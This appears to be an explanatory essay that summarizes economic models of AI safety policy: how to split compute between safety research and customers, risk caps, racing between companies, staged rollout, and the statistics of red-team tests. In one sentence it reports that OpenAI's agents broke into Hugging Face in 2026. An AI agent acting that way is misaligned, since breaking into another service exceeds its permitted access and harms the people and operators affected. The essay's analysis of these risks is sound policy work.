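### What safety knowledge is worth

Gan's regulator minimizes H. A budget limits how much service customers may lose, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late. In Appendix B of the paper, this gives a Hamiltonian that the best plan makes as small as possible at each moment:

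η − M × dF/dt − A × dS/dt − νb

M is the value of one more unit of capability, A is the value of one more unit of safety knowledge, b is the current value of services to customers, and ν converts services into hazard. Knowledge is useful, so A is a shadow value instead of a shadow cost. It follows

dA/dt = −η, with A(T) = 0

where T is the date at which the period ends. The end condition holds because the baseline assumes that the danger is over by then. The solution is that A(t) equals all the hazard still ahead at time t. This makes sense, because a little more knowledge reduces every later hazard by the same small percentage. On the full-speed path A starts at 1.386, is still 1.04 after 15 months, and then falls to zero within three.

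At the best division of compute, moving a little from customers to safety gains as much value as it loses. With square-root returns on both sides, the ratio s/i is therefore proportional to (A/b₁)², where b₁ is the value that a fixed share of compute would bring to customers at that moment.

That ratio falls over time if the productivity of safety research is constant, models do not get worse and compute grows at least twice as fast as the discount rate. The result applies while neither share has hit a limit. The safety share can fall relative to the customer share without itself shrinking, because the share for capability research may also change.

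Safety work comes early partly because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. But over the first 15 months of the full-speed path, A falls by only a quarter, while b₁ roughly quadruples as compute grows and models improve. So in this calibration, the main reason to do safety work early is that compute is worth less to customers then.

The calculation also depends on knowledge growing with the *share* of compute in safety research. Five percent produces as much learning in the first month as in the fifteenth, when it is nearly six times as much compute. Gan shows that if learning also rises with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute no longer affects the comparison. The ratio would then fall by about 3 percent a month at the start of the period, instead of 15. As models improve, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive to reverse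 the order.

### From 75 to 51 percent

The main comparison lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. Capability research stays at 50 percent of compute. These are the best plans that Gan found, with the two-stage figure in the last column calculated from the first case:

| Plan | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe | If full speed carries a 25% risk |
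|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The two-stage plan switches after about 12 months. By then it has added the equivalent of 7.7 months of ordinary safety research, compared with 4.4 under the constant plan. That extra knowledge cuts the hazard by almost half in the remaining six months, which are the most dangerous.

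A computer search produced the staged plans, and Gan does not claim they are the best possible. Using twelve stages instead of two gains about one percentage point, so a regulator would lose little by using the two-stage plan.

### Customers or capability research

The regulator can also move compute from capability research to safety. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it adds months of exposure to state hazard. At the constant plan in the table, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research cuts 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers.

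Slower research also delays every improvement that customers receive. Their total loss depends on what happens after the takeoff period, when capability research stops and frees half of the company's compute. If customers can use all of the freed compute at once, finishing late delays that gain, and they lose 68 percent more when the company takes compute from research than when it takes compute directly from them. It's then better to take it from customers. If they can't use the freed compute, they lose about 6 percent less when the company takes compute from research, and it's better to slow research as well.

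That answer depends on how the company initially divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64 percent, slowing it loses less value, regardless of what customers can use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

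### A monthly risk cap and a deadline

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain capability is developed. It offers four options:

- a temporary pause, with all compute serving customers
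- minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent
- a delay of, say, nine months before companies may use a new model for AI research
- a cap on risk, such as 1 percent per company per month, with outside assessors to enforce it

The United States also has a lead to protect. The group estimates that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading American company stopped. This implies a deadline. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out the conditions under which a government can promise to meet both the cap and the deadline.

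The example has a cap of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. The company therefore needs

S ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) = 4.05

If all compute went to safety research, knowledge would grow 2.74 times as fast as usual, or by 0.236 a month. Knowledge would then take at least 4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months to reach 4.05. The deadline is 30 months, the usual 18 plus the one-year lead.

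Productivity, σ, could be lower than its fitted value. At half that value, acquiring the same knowledge takes 34.4 months. No schedule can keep both promises if σ is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

Productivity above 0.57 of the fitted value may not be enough, because a company that spends everything on safety never develops the final model. Gan's solution is to do only safety research for a year and then follow the same full-speed path as before. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research needs 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, leaving the rest for safety. With this plan, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers get nothing for two and a half years. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether another plan would work.

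The thresholds depend on both the cap and the risk at full speed. With the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent per company, the same arithmetic gives at least 19.3 months of safety work and a minimum productivity of 0.64. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk and the cap stayed at 0.0492, the figures would fall to 10.5 months and 0.35. Gan instead lowers the cap along with the risk, which leaves the minimum productivity at 0.57.

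Learning first is also less attractive if early knowledge becomes obsolete. In the baseline, a year's pause devoted to safety works best at the start. If half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises and safety research becomes three times as productive, the pause works best after nine months.

### When slowing down adds risk

A risk cap is a feedback rule because the company slows whenever the hazard reaches the limit. Low productivity therefore causes delay. At half the fitted productivity, the version Gan simulates needs 25 extra months, and at a quarter it needs 52. Fixed shares of compute are closer to an open-loop plan, because they set the dates in advance and leave the risk uncertain.

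If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares can do harm, because the company spends longer at each level of capability without learning anything useful. In the example, minimum shares for customers and safety then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a delay on using new models for research raises it by 16.8 points.

An early pause still lowers the risk by 4.7 points in that case. Compute builds up during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that crossing them faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it did, the pause could raise the risk instead.

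The cap has its own problem because somebody has to measure the hazard. An epidemic planner could at least count infections, but the event this cap is meant to prevent has never happened, so assessors would have to infer its probability from tests and arguments.

### Judgments in place of measurements

The productivity of safety research, σ, also comes from a judgment. The AI Futures Project estimated that outside risk assessments and a government cap would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that these measures would have the same effect as a year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual, and solved for the σ that makes the two effects equal. An estimate of 50 percent instead of 40 would have given a σ of 0.060, and an estimate of 30 percent would have given 0.117. The minimum of 0.57 is a fraction of this inferred σ.

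Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. State and step hazard each make up half of the total hazard at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range. The milder 25 percent case matches a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, but surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

Some conclusions are less sensitive to these inputs than others. Multiplying all hazards by the same number changes the level of risk but not the best timing of safety work. Changing the 40 percent judgment to 30 or 50 percent changes the risk under the twelve-stage plan from 51 percent to 43 or 58 percent, respectively. A government could use the model to compare schedules, but the percentages would be a poor basis for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

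### How this differs from reopening

In Gan's model, a catastrophe is final, whereas epidemic planners can recover from a mistake. The planner therefore tries to prevent any catastrophe, and a rule that responds to the number of past catastrophes would not help.

Nothing spreads in Gan's model, so it has no reproduction number and no threshold at 1. It also has no equivalent of recovery. Infections decline if people stay home for long enough, but a capable AI system stays equally dangerous until somebody learns how to make it safer, so waiting by itself only adds state hazard.

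In the SIR model, the stock of protection is immunity, which a population acquires by falling ill. In Gan's model, it is safety knowledge, which a company can acquire with compute before the danger arrives, so the best plans start with precaution even when no harm has occurred.

For a rollout, the most important difference is that the customers' share of compute, i, doesn't appear in the hazard equation. In Gan's model, an AI system is equally dangerous whether it serves a thousand people or a billion. The results therefore apply to the speed of development, not to how widely a company should release the systems it has. If hazard did rise with use, moving compute from customers to safety would reduce hazard both by limiting use and by adding safety work, so the case for moving it would be stronger.

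### Three companies instead of one planner

These two papers give a single regulator control of everything and model the rival only as a deadline. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies each have their own models and choose their own speed. One company will win a large commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

If one of the three companies arrives a month later, it loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls. It controls only a third of the industry's hazard, so it will wait only if a month's delay by all three companies would cut the cumulative hazard by more than 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. A rule that delays all three leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so the delay is worthwhile for the group if it cuts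 the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies compete | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff. It leaves out what customers lose during the 69-month wait and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so that wait isn't a recommendation for society.

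Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the 50 percent in the first row, so that figure is an input. The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between competition and the common rule. If each company first has to count the full hazard of its own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent. In the milder case, where full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the two figures are 69 and 20 percent.

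One company acting alone reduces the probability of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

More safety research doesn't end the race either. In September 2026 five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed. If the accord led every company in the model to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, they would put the other 75 percent into capability research. The risk would then be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

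If each company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the common pace on their own. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and immediate publication would also help foreign rivals.

### Deploying before a rival does

Companies in that model still slow down somewhat when the danger is great. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which the size of the danger has no effect at all. Two sides are developing artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy it takes everything. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, p the probability that the system is safe, and D the loss that each side suffers if it isn't. The payoffs are

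Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

A catastrophe causes the follower the same loss, D, as the leader, so D cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V is above I/p, however severe the catastrophe.

In an invented example with I = 1, p = 0.8 and D = 20, each side would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 1.25. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 6.25, and the two sides together gain only if it is worth more than 11.25, because both suffer the loss. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 6.25 the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the upper limit of the region rises to 26.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25.

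The result depends on an assumption in the follower's payoff that the other side deploys at once with the same risk, so holding back never prevents a catastrophe. If the rival would also wait, holding back avoids the loss, and D matters again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the players in that model have not started racing yet.

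In Gan's model of three companies, by contrast, each company adds its own hazard, so a company that holds back removes part of the total. Which version is more realistic depends on whether one company's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One makes the leader alone liable for an unsafe system. In the example, that liability would have to be 40, or twice D, to delay deployment until both sides together gain from it. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of human ruin, but a smaller amount would still raise the threshold. The other guarantees the loser a share of the prize, and in the example that share would have to be 44 percent.

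An agreement between two countries could let both wait, but it would become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of compute keep growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country can advance if it secretly breaks the agreement. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped if it breaks the agreement at the start, but 5.7 months if it does so two years into the pause.

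The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring. With Gan's assumed costs, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The calculation with the risk cap, by contrast, held the rival's catch-up time at 12 months.

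## Rollout when the danger is unknown

Gan's planner knows how dangerous each level of capability is and only has to decide how fast to reach it. A real developer or regulator has a rough idea at best. Their belief about the danger then becomes part of the state, because it comes from past evidence and affects future decisions.

The belief can change in two ways. Under learning by waiting, evidence builds up over time however few people use the system, for example because researchers keep testing it. Under learning by use, evidence comes only from people using the system, so nobody learns anything while access is closed.

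If evidence about the danger arrives with time alone, a slow rollout is favoured because the planner can decide later with better information. But if the evidence comes only from use, a slow rollout delays it. Gan points out that waiting can also be dangerous, since a system that already exists may do harm while people study it.

### A technology that may turn out to be harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) contains the best-known model of learning by waiting. Each sector of the model economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability p, the new technology has harmful uses that will cause a "disaster", which arrives at a constant hazard rate h.

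After a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers yearly damage of D times its output. D is at least 1, so the sector would be better off with the old technology, but with probability s it can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that students learn less with them.

As long as no disaster happens, the planner grows more confident:

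dp/dt = −hp(1 − p)

Adoption doesn't appear in this equation, so the planner learns just as fast if nobody uses the technology. In the numerical example, p starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, p falls to 8.4 percent, and after 40 years to 3.3 percent.

A sector should switch to the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > p × h × s × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

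Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and r is the discount rate. (Acemoglu and Lensman use other letters and include a further factor that equals 1 in their example.) The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, p × h × s is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's future output plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's future output.

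As p falls and the new technology pulls ahead, one sector after another passes this test, starting with those where D is lowest. In the example, D is spread evenly from 1 to 5, half of the sectors using the new technology get stuck, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the old and new technologies grow at 2 and 2.6 percent a year. By the formula, the safest sector switches after 18 years, a sector with a D of 3 after 35, and the most dangerous after 43. Adoption is therefore gradual and convex, meaning that it speeds up.

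Rollout speeds up because the planner weighs the damage by its probability, p. When p halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much damage, and p falls by nearly the same percentage every year. Without learning, p would stay at 20 percent and only about 1 percent of sectors would have switched after 40 years, compared with 78 percent with learning.

But the gradual path also requires the sectors to differ. If they were all alike, the planner would wait and then switch the whole economy on a single day. According to the paper's *Online Appendix* (2024), learning would favour adoption that slows over time if the sectors differed in how useful the technology was but not in how much damage it could do. For an AI developer, the practical advice would be to open the least dangerous uses first and add others as confidence grows.

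Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose each firm counts only the square root of D, so a damage of 5 in the most dangerous sector is counted as about 2.2. All sectors then switch within about 30 years instead of 43. A separate tax for each sector can correct this. A single tax across all sectors delays adoption but can't change the order in which they adopt, so if the most dangerous sectors are those where firms bear the least damage, they will still adopt first. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning adoption in the most dangerous sectors.

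### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Suppose the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6. One would expect the planner to adopt it sooner. These are the shares of sectors using it, calculated from the formula above:

| Years without a disaster | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
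| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Rollout of the faster technology starts earlier, but full adoption takes 59 years instead of 43 because of the term (D − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N). Damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, so a sector that gets stuck suffers damage that grows every year. The present value of all future net damage is about 71 times this year's net damage at 2.6 percent growth, and 500 times at 3.8 percent, where growth almost cancels the discounting. The technology's benefits also lie mostly in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of their value.

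The example is sensitive to the discount rate, which is only 0.2 percentage points above the faster growth rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears.

This result also requires damage that is large and proportional to productivity. If a disaster did the same damage however productive the technology was, faster growth would speed up adoption. Faster growth would also speed up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, because a sector stuck with the technology would still gain from its growth. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage fits AI better, because a more capable model can also do more harm when someone misuses it. That is plausible for hacking or disinformation, but less clear for harms such as job losses,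 which may level off once AI has taken over a task.

### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time alone reveals the danger, which Gans calls "lab learning." Many of the harms people worry about depend on how users respond. Researchers can test in a lab whether a chatbot writes essays, but not what happens to education once every student has one. Gans instead assumes that people learn about the danger through use.

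The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption, and with probability p it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of adoption. That chance is zero without adoption, and full adoption shows for certain whether AI is harmful.

If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully whenever

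p < (1 + v)b/(d + vb)

where v is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own payoffs.) Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a v of 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt if the chance of harm were below 33 percent. With learning by use, the limit rises to 49 percent. At 40 percent, for instance, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has an expected gain of 0.54, because the planner will continue only if the technology has turned out to be safe.

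The best first-period adoption under the different assumptions is as follows, where waiting has a 60 percent chance of revealing a harm:

| Chance of harm | No learning | By use, reversible | By use, irreversible | By waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |

With the same beliefs and the same stakes, the optimal amount of rollout ranges from none to full. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use leads an optimist to hold some rollout back in case of bad news, and a pessimist to try a limited amount because good news would justify going further.

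Gans's argument depends on harm becoming visible within one period. The planner has much less reason to hurry if the harm takes ten years to show or is so rare that it might not occur in the first period. The argument also doesn't apply to a catastrophe that nobody survives, because nobody could learn from it. Gans has more familiar harms in mind, such as job losses and misinformation. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, adds that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during the pause.

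A beta test, in which a limited group of people use the system first, is an option between full release and none. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that such a test is worth running even when an immediate full release would do more harm than good on average. It proposes that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a test and use the results to approve or withdraw the system. Taxing developers for the harm they cause works less well if they are too optimistic, because they expect to owe little tax.

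Their example of a real beta test is Project Glasswing, although Anthropic's first reason for limiting access was that its safeguards were too weak.

In this model, a small test is always worthwhile partly because of the assumption that the chance of learning something rises very steeply with the first few testers. If that chance grew with the square root of the sample size, 1 percent of a conclusive sample would give a 10 percent chance of a result. But for a rare harm, the chance of seeing even one case is close to proportional to the amount of use, so 1 percent of the sample gives little more than 1 percent of the full sample's chance.

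### A speed limit that adapts

A regulator usually knows less about a system than the company that built it, and the company may be more willing to risk other people's safety. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and look for a policy that works even when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows, and decides how fast to raise it as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays no tax.

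"Speed limit" is a slightly misleading name, because the policy restricts how far the technology has advanced by a given date more than how fast it is advancing. A company that has moved slowly may jump straight to the current cap.

The cap gives the best possible worst-case guarantee over every way the company might learn and a wide range of preferences it might have. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan.

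We still need to show that the cap never does worse. If the company goes up to the cap, it carries out the regulator's plan. If it stops below the cap, it must have seen bad news or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Suppose a harmful technology causes a loss of 3 for society and 1 for the company, and a safe one brings each of them a gain of 1. If there is nothing more to learn, the company stops when it thinks harm is more than 50 percent likely, but society would want it to stop above 25 percent. Anything that makes the company hesitate therefore gives society an even stronger reason to hesitate.

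Like the robust epidemic control of Barnett and colleagues, the policy prepares for a bad case, but here the uncertainty is about what a company knows and wants. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), showed what can go wrong with a tax that is not backed by a cap. Each period without a disaster can make the company just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. In the worst case, there is no limit to the harm to society.

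The regulator also doesn't have to commit to the speed limit in advance, because the cap at every date is what it would choose from that point on. Many policies, by contrast, work only if people believe that the regulator will stick to them later, when it would rather do something else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with both properties.

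One assumption that matters a good deal for AI is that scale is irreversible, so the cap can stop rising but never fall. This fits published model weights, but a hosted model can be withdrawn within a day, as Fable 5 was in June 2026. For hosted models, the regulator would also want the power to lower the cap, and could start with a higher one if the harm ends when access does.

The other assumption is that the danger is either present or absent, so that wider use makes a good technology better and a bad one worse. But in the illustrative rollout model, the first uses are worth having even when κ, the number of incidents a month at full use, is 15, and only wider access does net harm. The proof doesn't cover such a technology. The speed limit's guarantee still holds in an extension where a bad technology can become good over time, as safety research or new laws reduce the harm.

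The theorems also don't determine where the cap should be, which depends on the regulator's beliefs. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove the letter right, but it does show that a few years without significant harm are weak evidence against future harm.

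### How long a trial takes

The rollout model makes it possible to put numbers on learning by use. Suppose incidents don't spread, and the developer knows that κ is either 10 or 20. It considers these equally likely, and the truth is 20. Let E be the amount of use so far in full-use months, so that a month at a 50 percent rollout counts as half. After N incidents, the odds in favour of 20 are

2^N × e^(−10E)

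Each incident doubles the odds, because it is twice as likely under the higher rate, and each stretch of use without incidents lowers them. With 20 incidents per full-use month, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by 20 ln 2 − 10, or 3.86, per full-use month. Odds of 20 to 1 require a logarithm of 3.00, which takes 0.78 full-use months:

| Rollout share | Months needed | Incidents by then | New incidents per extra month |
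|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5 | about 16 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | about 16 | 10 |

In this example, the cautious trial takes ten times as long to provide the same information, and it causes just as many incidents because the incidents are the evidence. This is Gans's point in its simplest form.

As the last column shows, a smaller rollout does limit the harm done while incident reports are delayed. When reports arrive late, the developer keeps causing harm after enough incidents have occurred to justify stopping. With the 170-day average delay for self-driving incidents, about 56 further incidents would occur at a 50 percent rollout and about 6 at 5 percent.

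If the developer ignored learning and planned for an average κ of 15, its best opening share would be 0.26. Suppose it instead chooses one share, holds it until the expected evidence reaches 20 to 1, and then switches to the best plan for the true κ. With the costs and benefits used earlier, the best opening share rises to about 0.36, because opening wider lets the developer learn sooner and act on what it learns. A 170-day reporting delay lowers the best share to about 0.29, removing most of the increase.

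These are averages, and a single trial can mislead. After 0.78 full-use months, the odds have reached 20 to 1 in slightly less than half of trials. In about 15 percent of trials, the developer has seen so few incidents that the evidence still favours the wrong rate. A developer that wants to be sure needs to run the trial longer, or to decide after each incident whether to continue.

The time required also grows in proportion to how rare the incidents are. To tell whether full use leads to 0.01 or 0.02 incidents a month, the developer would need a thousand times as much use, or about 65 years with everybody on the system.

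### What a clean record shows

Rare harms will usually not show up in a trial. If each use independently causes harm with probability q, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a q of about 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper limit on q after n uses without harm.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators rely on it. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to AI trials. A developer that never checks conversations for bad medical advice won't find any, even if its model gives it.

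Safety tests of AI models are often too small to rule out the harms they are meant to exclude. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still plausibly have a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57 percent. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts will miss the problem 73 percent of the time. Lowering that chance to 5 percent takes almost 3,000 prompts, but the largest public test set the paper reviews has 2,100. For a fault that affects one prompt in 100, about 300 prompts are enough to reach the same 5 percent.

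A small trial has the same strengths and weaknesses. With 10,000 conversations, a developer is practically certain to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 0.1 percent chance of showing up in the trial, but a service with 250 million conversations a year would average 25 of them annually. Even if the trial finds no harmful conversations, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 75,000 a year.

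Even these limits are too optimistic if the uses aren't independent. A thousand conversations with ten enthusiastic testers reveal less than one conversation with each of a thousand people, and vetted partners are unlikely to attempt the misuse to be expected after a public release. The record also covers only the model that people used, so little of it carries over to the next model.

More use of the same kind doesn't help with harms that appear only at scale. Suppose incidents do spread, with a β of 2, a κ of 10 and an average repair time of one month. The number of active incidents then settles at these levels:

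| Rollout share | Without spread | With spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 4 | 20 |
| 50% | 5 | grows without limit |

At a 5 percent rollout, each incident causes only 0.1 others on average, and the developer would need years of data to notice that incidents are spreading. If it widens access in steps and checks whether incidents grow faster than use, it can detect the spread somewhere between 20 and 40 percent. That is close to the rollout level at which incidents no longer die out, so the steps have to be small and incidents have to be reported quickly.
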